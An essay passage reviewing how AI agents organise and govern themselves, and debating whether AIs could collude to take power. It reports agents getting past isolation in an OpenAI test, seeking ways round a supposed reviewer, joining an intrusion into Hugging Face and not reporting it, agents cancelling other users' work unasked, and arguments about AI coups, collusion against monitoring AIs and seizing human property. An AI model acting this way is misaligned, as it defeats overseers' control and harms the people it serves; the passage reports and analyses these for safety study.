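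Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but a simpler explanation, from the company's announcement, is that seven of the ten agents had died. The survivors then voted to create a new member called Lux. The administrator marked the law as carried out and the survivors published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared.

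Corruption failed too, because of the same commitment problem, which in this case protected the town. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to trade something for a vote and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, only two vote trades and no bribes went through. The rest failed because the promised money didn't arrive, or the other agent voted the opposite way or returned the payment.

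### How far can we trust the towns?

Emergence AI ran each town several times but published the details of only one run, which it considered representative. It reports that the general pattern was the same each time but the numbers varied, and we can't tell by how much without the other runs. The ten members of a single-model town are also too alike to count as ten independent tests.

The company also chose cheaper models because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. Claude Sonnet was in the middle of Anthropic's range, while GPT-5-mini was small even by the standards of its time. The GPT agents died because they didn't do what they needed to do to survive, so we can learn little from their town about how a stronger OpenAI model would govern. All four models are now out of date.

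The instructions also encouraged trouble. The "conflict mediator" was told to create conflict, including through physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist was told to take whatever it could. The arson tool was described as only for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos", which could encourage a model to use it as part of its role. Some of the difference between the towns may therefore reflect how each model plays a role, and agents doing ordinary work might behave differently.

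Finally, no group of people played the same game, so the experiment compares AI models only with one another and doesn't show whether any of them governs better than people. Ten people who knew that the fires were harmless might have started many of them for fun, or they might have organised a fire brigade by the second day. A second season began in June with Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models and with unexpected shocks to the towns, according to JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026). The shocks should be a better test of whether agents can adapt their laws.

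### Changing the rules before everyone starves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Gregory Rehm of Meta tested self-government in a simulated fishery where five AI agents wrote their own laws as short computer programs. Before each vote, software ran the proposed law and showed the agents what it would do. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically in every later round. Laws could limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or remove a member from the group.

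Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round, so the group needed 35. An agent that fell short and had no savings left starved. Rehm compared three lakes, and counted a run as a success if the fishery lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved:

| Catch the lake could sustain per round | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falling to 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Falling to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

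Writing laws seems to help when there are enough fish for everyone. With laws, 30 of 40 runs succeeded, compared with 21 of 40 without them, with five runs per condition for each of eight models. The difference is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons. When fish became scarce, laws made almost no difference.

The poorest lake could feed exactly four agents. Removing one member early would have saved the rest, and the agents could see this. Across all three lakes, 17 percent of proposals would have removed a member named in the preview, but only 1.6 percent of those passed, compared with 35 percent of proposals to limit catches.

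Refusing to expel a colleague isn't obviously bad government, and plenty of people would do the same, but the agents' refusals depended heavily on how the law was presented. Rehm showed voters the same removal law in different forms. They approved it 8 percent of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Showing them the full program didn't close the gap, even though most of them correctly described the removal in their own words.

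Self-interest mattered too. One Qwen model supported its own proposals 85 percent of the time when they turned out to remove somebody else, but only 3 percent when they turned out to remove the model itself. But changing one sentence in the instructions could raise agents' willingness to remove themselves from 2.5 to 91 percent. A political system whose members are swayed this easily would be simple to manipulate, for instance by a member who learned to word proposals well.

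Rehm also tried three changes to the system in the poorest lake:

- **A dictator:** one agent could pass laws without a vote. Success rose to 15 percent, though with so few runs this could be chance.
- **More reasoning:** the agents thought for longer before proposing and voting. Success rose to 27.5 percent, and in every successful run the group had removed at least one member.
- **A treasury:** the group started with 100 units in reserve, which it could share out only by passing a law. Success also rose to 27.5 percent, nearly always with all five members still alive.

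The treasury result is less impressive than it looks. Even with the lake at its smallest, the group was short by only 7 units per round, so 100 units could have covered all 12 rounds. The agents had enough food to save everyone and the legal power to distribute it, yet 29 of 40 runs ended in starvation or a ruined fishery. Piatti and colleagues had found that agents often failed to work out what their combined catches would lead to, and the power to make laws doesn't correct that failure.

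### Authority that nobody handed over

In all these experiments, people had already solved much of the problem of founding a government. Emergence AI's agents began with a town hall, a voting rule and an administrator to carry out their decisions. Rehm's laws were enforced automatically, so no agent could disobey them. Faulkner's voters could choose whether to follow their leader, but they didn't have to decide whether they needed one, who could stand for election or who could vote.

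Automatic enforcement may be realistic for AIs, because a computing platform could enforce laws on the agents that share it. That would be a big advantage over human governments, which rely on police and courts. But whoever controls the platform would then have the ultimate authority, and the agents would have to agree on who that is before they could rely on automatic enforcement.

A government shows its authority mainly when people who lose a vote comply anyway. The Claude town hardly tested this, because only about 7 of its 332 votes were "no" votes. The mixed town had far more disagreement, and most of its members had died by the end.

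## How do AI agents organise themselves when they do real work together?

In July 2026, AI agents were taking a test of hacking skill at OpenAI, which intended each of them to work alone. About 1,200 got around that isolation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The group was much larger than the population of any simulated town. It began with no institutions, but within days it had coordinators, a division of labour and rules about shared property. About 700 of the agents went on to take part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

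The fullest account of how the agents organised themselves is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Many of the counts are therefore estimates.

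### From a request for help to a chain of command

One agent started the main message board just to ask for ideas, after concluding that its task was impossible. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board and had sent over a thousand messages.

About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget arrived and asked the founder for its notes. The founder sent them, reasoning that this successor could take over the research. The successor decided that it should delegate rather than "own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor.

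The successor also turned some long-running agents into recruiters. These recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would help the group but might cause those agents to fail their own tasks.

Nobody elected the successor, whose authority seems to have come from having the founder's notes, plenty of computing time and a plan. When the group's priorities changed on July 11, other agents took over much of the coordination, and hundreds switched projects within hours.

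Conventions spread quickly too. Agents gave themselves names and labelled their messages as questions, answers, offers or alerts. On the evening of July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. Other agents copied it over the following day.

The agents also had something like property rules. An agent could be the "owner" of a shared file, tell others to "HOLD", or "VETO" a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to change the file. It checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and went ahead when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate. This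 resembles human customary law, in which earlier cases guide later ones.

Other agents treated the rules as a formality. One gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead. Some ignored holds or overwrote each other's work. But vetoes could work even between agents with no power over each other. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes an agent that wanted to contact a real person and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it.

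On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name. Agents then began using digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from whoever holds a particular secret key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### What made it so easy?

Most of these agents were near-copies of each other. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, reports in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that one internal OpenAI model did most of the work and a second accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. Agents often understood messages that seem far too cryptic for an outsider, which METR suggests may be because they were the same or similar AIs with similar tasks. If so, their similarity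 gave them the advantage that copies should have in forming conventions.

They also shared a goal, which was to find a general way to pass a test that many of them could not pass honestly. One agent's success did not harm the others, and any discovery could help them all. So the case is strong evidence that near-identical agents with a common aim can organise very fast, but we can learn little from it about whether agents with opposed interests could agree on anything.

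Many of the agents that risked their own results for the group had little to lose. One reasoned that sacrifice was "rational" because its own prospects were already close to zero. Another prepared a similarly risky experiment but called it off minutes before submitting its work, because the experiment might have made it fail its own task. A few agents traded favours, such as agreeing to look after each other's work if one of them crashed.

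The group's judgement was much worse than its organisation. A thousand near-copies can divide up work very well and still all make the same mistake. The agents had read the same paper and come to believe that a reviewer would read the records of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated, but OpenAI had no such check. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out answers that would have earned full marks, and they then spent days looking for a way past the nonexistent reviewer.

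METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have, but nobody knows how 1,200 people would have organised under the same conditions.

### When everyone assumes it is someone else's job

Even agents with a common aim can leave important work undone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The goals were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

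No agent or team could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient, but the cost goal left enough money to treat only 14. Teams generally gave more weight to saving money over saving lives than single agents did.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than about 5 for two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. So we can't predict how safely a team of copies of an agent will behave by testing that agent alone, and we can't predict much by testing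 the team on a different job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did. These three differences statistically account for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explain the recommender results much less well. The counts also depend on how another Claude model read the transcripts.

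Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change anyone's code, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this made teams about as safe as single agents.

These agents had no conflict of interest, so their failures support Hanson's point that a group with shared values can still coordinate badly. In the July case, according to Axios, only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI what was going on, and none did. Diffusion of responsibility may partly explain this, but those agents also had a motive to keep quiet.

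AI agents that are near-copies of each other can also get in each other's way by reacting the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. More jobs were completed when each agent was given a different number to base its choice on than when all nine were given the same number.

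*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes agents that kept avoiding a road after a shared warning about it, even though their journeys on the other road were long. People may have less trouble with this because they differ more from one another than the agents do.

### One agent each, or one for everybody?

Many working agents will serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) set up 77 scenarios in which several users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other, or a single agent handled everyone's requests. The requests conflicted only mildly and left room for compromise.

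These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome or, for the clinic, of urgent cases that agents handled fully:

| What the users shared | One agent per user | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with added leadership or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 or 8 |
| Software release with a deadline | 81% | 92% | 97% |
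| Clinic appointments | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

Agents sharing a computing budget were less likely to act at all in larger groups. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in groups of 4 to 10 percent in groups of 16. The GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, presumably because some of the cancelled jobs were less valuable. But few people would want an agent that lets others delete their work to improve the overall result.

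Messaging didn't always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents handled 81 percent of cases when they had only the shared calendar and patient notes, but 69.5 percent when they could also message one another.

The single agent for everyone is a rough stand-in for a merged AI. It sees all the requests and has no reason to favour one user, and its better results fit Dai's view that merging removes many of the problems of coordination. However, the last column suggests that separate agents can do as well or better with a suitable procedure. For the software release, telling Opus 5 agents which changes mattered most was enough. For the clinic, the researchers told agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers.

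The last column shows that much of the shortfall came from missing rules, which are easy to supply once somebody knows what they should be. It doesn't prove that separate agents are inherently better, because the single agent worked from its original instructions. Paliskara and colleagues wrote the missing rules themselves, and no group of human assistants did the same jobs for comparison.

### When a team is worth having

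Adding agents also adds computing power, and a team can look good for that reason alone. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies, found 123 comparisons in which teams beat a single attempt by one model. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts and combine its answers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that one agent does at least as well as a team when both are allowed the same amount of thinking, unless the single agent has trouble using all the text it is given.

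There is a mathematical reason to expect this, which is that if every agent has the same information, discussion can't add any. It can help only by getting them to put more effort into using what they already have. Teams have more to gain when each member knows something different, as in Han's card puzzle.

A team's success also depends heavily on how well the job divides into parts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with equal computing power. The best teams scored 81 percent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where members could look into separate questions, and 9 percent higher on web research. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Teams also tended to do worse once a single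 agent could do more than about 45 percent of a task, because there was less left to gain and coordinating took the same effort.

In January, *CooperBench* (2026) reported that pairs of agents succeeded at programming tasks only 25 percent of the time, about half as often as one agent doing both jobs. Results have improved since then. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), newer models rebuilt whole programs without seeing the original code. Teams did better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much.

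Most of the benefit came from planning. A lead agent that used helpers only to explore how the original program behaved, and wrote the code itself, did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Adding planners kept improving the result, but adding coders beyond four hardly helped because the lead had to fit together more separate files.

Large teams of AI agents can do remarkable work when the job suits them. Paliskara and colleagues mention that a large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But for many jobs that a company would give to a department of people, one agent with more time to think may be the better choice. This could be an advantage over people, who often have to form organisations because no individual can do the whole job. An agent that needs less help from others avoids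 some coordination problems, even if it is no better than people at solving them.

### A village of personal agents

In June 2026, agents with different owners had a chance to make rules together. Edge City, which organises temporary communities, and the Cosmos Institute, which funds work on AI and human flourishing, offered personal agents to people staying at a month-long village in northern California. The village had 239 agents, according to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*. A resident built the agents a forum, where they wrote 469 posts and worked on a "living constitution" for their community.

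The organisers report no vote to adopt the constitution and no dispute that agents settled under it. It is therefore better evidence that agents will draft a charter than that they can govern themselves by one. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese press account, adds that two apparent participants in one forum discussion were posting from the same account. In another discussion, an agent proposed packaging the forum's conversations and selling them. Others objected, and the argument went on for several rounds. Human communities have these problems too, and they need some way of settling them.

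The village's agents also allocated real money. Residents created 82 AI representatives, each with its own stated values, to distribute a community fund. In each of ten rounds, the representatives estimated how much good different amounts of money would do for each proposal, and a program combined the estimates to divide $1,000 among them. The money went to things like a sauna, material for 3D printers and a bucket hat made from old fishing nets.

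One owner said their representative had voted much as they would have, but owners did not confirm the final allocation. The formula turned 82 opinions into a decision, and the agents never had to negotiate a compromise or accept one they disliked.

Agents negotiated introductions between residents much faster than the residents accepted them. The agents held 11,593 short negotiations about whether their owners should meet. In those that led to an introduction, the typical negotiation took 4.9 seconds, while the two people typically needed 20 hours to say yes, almost 15,000 times as long. Of these introductions, 147 led to a conversation. Although each agent was helping its owner, some residents had more promising meetings than they could fit in, and the agents together used up the credits that paid for their computing.

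### A forum full of agents with nothing to decide

Moltbook, a much larger experiment, opened in January 2026 as a forum like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents and 4.2 million posts by October. The agents resemble a human crowd in some ways. For example, a few posts get most of the attention, and interest in a post fades at about the same rate as on Twitter.

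But such patterns don't require cooperation. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied the first 40 days and found very little that looked like a community. More than 91 percent of authors never returned to the discussion under their own post. Only 3.3 percent of interactions went both ways, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. Agents could downvote bad comments but did so for only about 1,000 of 6.7 million, and leaked passwords and advice on cyberattacks stayed up.

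*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about roughly the same period. It found that agents responded to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on outsiders. Both studies could be partly right, since an agent can copy a community's style and correct a newcomer in a comment, then never return to see what happened. The near-absence of negative votes suggests that any enforcement was weak.

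The agents' instructions explain much of their behaviour. Most agents fetched a checklist from Moltbook about every half hour and carried it out, with no lasting memory between visits and nothing to gain from taking part. When the platform strictly limited posting, their behaviour changed at once. Its advice to vote for good posts had no effect until voting became a step on the checklist. By October, the number of agents active each week had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak of about 124,000.

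In July, about 1,200 agents with a common problem invented mailboxes and signatures within days, while more than a hundred times as many agents on Moltbook had no working moderation after 40 days. Large numbers and the ability to talk were evidently not enough for agents to organise themselves. The July agents also had a reason to organise, and they ran for long enough to benefit from doing so.

### Designing the rules in advance

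Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, takes the July case as a warning that agents will form conventions and divide up work whether or not anyone has planned for it, possibly in pursuit of aims that nobody gave them. Törnberg draws on Ostrom and on studies of how science works to propose seven principles for groups of AI agents. In plain words:

1. Agents that benefit from a shared resource also have to contribute to it.
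2. Those with authority answer for their decisions, and others can appeal.
3. The group separates jobs that need different standards, such as judging whether a finding is sound and deciding how much attention it deserves.
4. Judges reach their opinions independently and, where possible, run on different models.
5. The group rewards useful criticism and corrects its mistakes.
6. People decide the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents work out how to pursue them.
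7. The group tests its own rules and revises them.

The July group contributed to shared resources fairly well but did badly on independent judgement, correcting mistakes and human direction. A few agents running on a different model and assigned to question the others' beliefs might have noticed that there was no evidence of a reviewer.

Agents can change identity easily, so Törnberg would hold the people or companies that run them accountable. Signatures like those in July would help an agent show that it is the same one as before, but they wouldn't stop its owner from starting another.

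Törnberg also cautions that principles from human institutions may not work for AI agents, and suggests testing them by giving matched groups of agents different rules. One place to try this is MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI researchers that applies five of the principles. Törnberg proposes that anyone who wants to publish an agent's research in such a journal must first earn credits by having their agents review other work. Agents could respond by writing many superficial reviews, so Törnberg suggests that the reviews should also be reviewed.

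## When would an advantage appear, and would humans be part of the arrangements?

Törnberg's principles leave people in charge of the goals, so they are useful only while people can still set the rules. How long that lasts depends partly on how quickly AIs become better than people at coordinating. People would have time to respond if the advantage grew slowly while they still controlled the chips, the money and the armies, but they might not if it arrived suddenly.

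### A slow rise can still go a long way

In an outline posted online for criticism, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI startup Mechanize, argued that the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree. He expects developers to improve it gradually, and some AIs to have more of it than others. In his view, AIs will probably coordinate only modestly better than people do when people hand over control of the world. A coalition of AIs that coordinates flawlessly would then be a later problem, which people could leave to their smarter successors.

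Barnett also pointed out that one party rarely holds more than about 80 percent of the power or wealth among nations, companies or individuals. AIs will come from competing projects, and even copies of one model may each have selfish goals. Coordinating efficiently is hard for any large group, whatever decision theory its members follow.

One critic suggested comparing species instead, since a single species holds nearly all the power on Earth. Another objected that a gradual rise can still end with AIs acting as one agent. Barnett agrees that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people can. So Barnett and the critics disagree about how much coordination a takeover needs, and whether AIs will have that much while people are still in charge.

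Kokotajlo thinks that human-level coordination would be enough for AIs to stage a coup. People have organised successful coups before, and he expects that AIs probably would too once they had a high chance of winning. If he is right, the point at which AIs overtake people at coordination matters less than the point at which they have enough power to win. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, but he writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup.

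### What should we see on the way?

If Barnett is right, power will concentrate step by step in larger groups of cooperating AIs, so the harms will become noticeable before they are extreme, and people can pull back if more coordination looks too dangerous. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar argument about power in general. Their example is Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to just switch off but not powerful enough to take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time in this middle range, where people can find problems and fix them.

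Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had compared AIs to captive dragons that will eventually look at each other, nod and roast their captors, however slowly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues replied that dragons don't exist, whereas language models have become much more controllable from one version to the next. That improvement is evidence about single models, but weaker evidence about groups, because a team of agents can behave much less safely than one agent running on the same model.

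Several critics doubt that noticing a problem would be enough. People have known for decades about the dangers of climate change and of keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning, and both dangers remain. One critic expects that truly dangerous AI will develop over a few years and that people will waste most of that time.

A slow rise could even give AIs a reason to act suddenly. If some AIs with goals that people don't share gained a big advantage over people, they might have to use it quickly or lose it, because AI-assisted research might soon produce equally capable AIs that do what people want. Barnett answered that AIs with unwanted goals might not act as a single side, because they might have as many conflicts with each other as with people.

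These views are hard to tell apart in advance. A long period without serious collusion would fit both Barnett's view and the dragon story, in which the AIs wait until they can win. Small failures are more informative. The July 2026 case at OpenAI was the kind of visible, survivable failure that Barnett expects, although none of the agents reported it. Developers' fixes for such cases will support Barnett if they keep working on more capable agents, and the critics if each fix works only until the next generation of models.

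Cooperation may also rise less smoothly than ability, as it did among the simple programs in Duclaux and colleagues' simulations. If it jumped suddenly, people would have less time to pull back than Barnett expects.

### A country to retire in

Even if AIs become far better at coordinating, people might be safe if the AIs' arrangements protected them too. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compared life among vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to sell, and they choose a country for its cheap goods and protection from theft and violence, not for how its people answer surveys about their values. If robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich economy.

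The argument depends on robots and people sharing the same law, which would make it hard for robots to stop protecting people's property without risking their own. But if Dai is right that AIs able to merge would need no law among themselves, there would be no law for people to share with them. Dai concluded that trying to carry today's legal institutions into the AI era would then probably be futile.

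This conclusion depends on AIs merging early and almost completely. If AIs ran the economy for a long time before they could merge, they would need contracts and courts in the meantime. If they merged into several blocs, the blocs would still need rules for dealing with each other.

The abstract of the University of Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) gives another reason why AIs might not need law. Rules help people partly because people can process only so much information, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law. But law also settles conflicts of interest, which such agents could still have if, for example, two AIs wanted the same power station.

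In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson suggests that people would be harder to leave out if they lived intermingled with robots, so that many alliances included both. They should also use the same or similar institutions, with as few formal differences between people and robots as possible. Separating people from AIs would then mean breaking up partnerships that some AIs wanted to keep.

When Kokotajlo compared people to horses, which lost out to a species that coordinates better, Hanson made the related point that horses didn't build humans or raise them as servants in a horse society. Kokotajlo replied with an imaginary country, Atlantis, which has the technology of ancient Greece and forbids its people to learn how European machines work. Atlantis hires Europeans as servants and craftsmen, and later as managers. By 1800 they outnumber the natives 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy.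 This all happens gradually and on Atlantean terms, but Kokotajlo thinks the natives should have expected to lose their power, and perhaps their lives, long before 1800.

The story is a good argument against the idea that starting out as servants would keep AIs loyal. It is a weaker argument against Hanson's case for shared law, because it leaves open whether the Europeans relied on Atlantean courts in their dealings with each other.

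A shared law would also have to last. In a later book about a society of emulated human brains, Hanson accepts that human property may be safe only while that society remains stable. A typical emulation might experience a thousand years in one calendar year. If legal orders lasted an average of 300 years at our pace and AI history ran 100 times as fast, they would last an average of three calendar years.

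Barnett doubted that history would speed up so much, recalling data in which wars had not become more frequent as economies grew. Barnett also expected people to prefer AIs that think well over AIs that think fast. A critic replied that economic growth had never made people think ten times faster, so past wars are weak evidence about whether AI would speed up history.

### Property rights for AIs only

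Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could be left out even if AIs did need law. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suppose that many AIs exist and enforce property rights among themselves. Those AIs would not have to recognise human property. If you see a farmer take eggs from his hens, you don't conclude that he might rob you next. Similarly, one AI could take things from people without losing the trust of other AIs.

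They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Few people would expect this arrangement to last, even though nobody could predict exactly how it would end. The comparison is harsh because humans, unlike mice, can negotiate, hire guards and switch things off. It fits better if AIs become so capable that these abilities make no difference.

Whether AIs could exclude people without weakening their trust in each other depends on where that trust comes from. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to inspect one another's minds, or to redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. An AI could then confirm that another respects AI property, regardless of how it treats people. But if AIs had to rely on reputation, as people do, an AI that broke its agreements with people would look like a risky partner to other AIs.

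Kokotajlo's example of the European empires suggests that exclusion doesn't require mind-reading. Barnett thinks colonialism is a poor comparison because it involved societies with separate legal systems, whereas AIs would develop within ours. But slavery existed within legal systems that protected the slaveholders' property very well.

A better argument from Barnett is that each generation of AIs will become obsolete as more capable ones appear, much as people will. AIs that expect this may not want to set a precedent that the strong can take from the weak. Rich societies generally don't take retired people's savings, even though retired people could hardly defend them by force. But this concern would protect humans only if AIs saw obsolete AIs and humans as similar cases. A rule that protected all AIs and no humans would give obsolete AIs the same security.

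### When would taking be cheaper than trading?

Barnett also argues that seizing human property would usually be a bad deal, even for AIs that could do it. War destroys resources and might fail, while an AI with valuable skills could get rich legally and buy what it wanted. And if people are too weak to threaten AIs, the AIs would gain little by defeating them.

This example uses invented numbers to show what must be true for this argument to work. Suppose the AIs act together and can try to seize everything people own. If they fail, people end up with all the resources that are left. In the last column, the seizure also makes AIs trust each other less, so they cooperate less well and lose another 10 percent of all resources.

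| | Risky seizure | Nearly safe seizure | Nearly safe, but AIs lose trust in each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it fails | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of all resources lost | 2% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Share the AIs can expect to end up with | 93.1% | 99.8% | 89.8% |
| Most that people could own before seizure pays | 6.9% | 0.2% | 10.2% |

In the first case, the AIs do better to leave people alone as long as people own less than 6.9 percent of everything. As AIs become more powerful, seizing people's property becomes less risky and costly, and the share that people can safely own shrinks to almost nothing. The question about trust matters so much because, as the last column shows, people could safely own about 50 times as much as in the middle case if robbing them damaged cooperation among AIs.

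As with Dai's two countries, some settlement would be better for both sides than fighting, but it might leave the weaker side with very little. In the middle case, people who owned 30 percent of everything could expect only 0.1 percent from a fight, so they would do better to give up nearly all of it peacefully and keep, say, 0.15 percent. They might still be well off, because if total wealth grew a thousandfold, that share would be worth one and a half times today's total. But they would need some assurance that the AIs wouldn't later take what they had kept.

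Critics also doubted that the losses Barnett expected from a war would deter an AI. An AI that expected to use the energy of whole stars might hardly care if a war on Earth set it back 50 years. People could also remain a threat even while weak, because they might build new AIs with different goals.

The danger could also come from humans. Suppose AIs could own property but not vote, and within a few years they held more than 95 percent of all capital. Human governments would be tempted to tax most of it away, which would give the AIs a shared reason to resist. Barnett agreed that such a fast shift in power is a serious problem, and proposed giving AIs legal rights so they could press their interests without revolting. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein compare people and AIs with mismatched goals to rival nations, and warn that existing legal institutions aren't ready for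 such AIs.

### Can people play AIs off against each other?

Law might not protect people, and Yudkowsky (2022) argues in points 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster, that competition among AIs couldn't either. In point 34, he claims that twenty superintelligences would leave humanity out of their cooperation, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't take part in agreements that rest on such reasoning.

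Point 35 is about using one AI to check another. Suppose one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design, and a capable enough checker could verify the commitment. Or the designer could hide a new superintelligence in the design, built so that the checker can see it would divide everything between the two AIs. In either case, people would know only that the design had passed the check.

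The two AIs don't need similar goals for this to work. A critic objected that AIs that each want to remake the whole universe are in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. But if people stay in control and shut both AIs down, each gets nothing. Both would prefer to get rid of people and toss a coin for the universe, since each would then have a 50 percent chance of getting everything.

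The same calculation gives either AI a reason to side with people against the other. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires that AIs make better allies for each other than people would. He thinks they would, because they could predict one another's reasoning and people couldn't. Kokotajlo adds that people would become a burden to their allies as AIs grew stronger, and that an AI could win human support with false promises and give up less than it would with real ones. These arguments are much stronger for vastly superhuman AIs than for early ones. Christiano expects early AIs to have to judge each other mainly by behaviour.

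In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that people can prevent collusion among AIs because it depends on conditions that designers control. Collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and know that they are all in this position. It is hardest among many different AIs with limited contact, especially if a single refusal would ruin the plan.

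Suppose each AI asked to join a plot has a 10 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal exposes the plot. If the AIs decide independently, the plot succeeds 73 percent of the time with three AIs and 12 percent of the time with twenty. But if the AIs are copies that always make the same choice, it succeeds 90 percent of the time, no matter how many copies there are.

A larger group can even help plotters if they don't need everyone to join. Another critic of Drexler pointed out that dictators often keep their inner circle small because a rebel in a larger one can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. This fits Drexler's conditions, since such a coup can succeed even if some members refuse to join.

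Anyone who calls collusion inevitable has to show that every arrangement to prevent it fails, whereas Drexler needs only one that works. When Drexler asked for something like a theorem, Yudkowsky replied that there probably wouldn't be a formal proof. He accepted that people might keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but asked how those AIs would stop somebody else from building stronger ones soon afterwards. Drexler answered that the weaker AIs could help people prepare strong defences first.

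It is less clear that developers will choose Drexler's conditions. The agents in the July case were mostly near-copies and got around their isolation. McCluskey thought the burden of avoiding collusion was manageable, but not one a typical software developer would naturally take on. He gave Drexler's ideas a 50 percent chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution.

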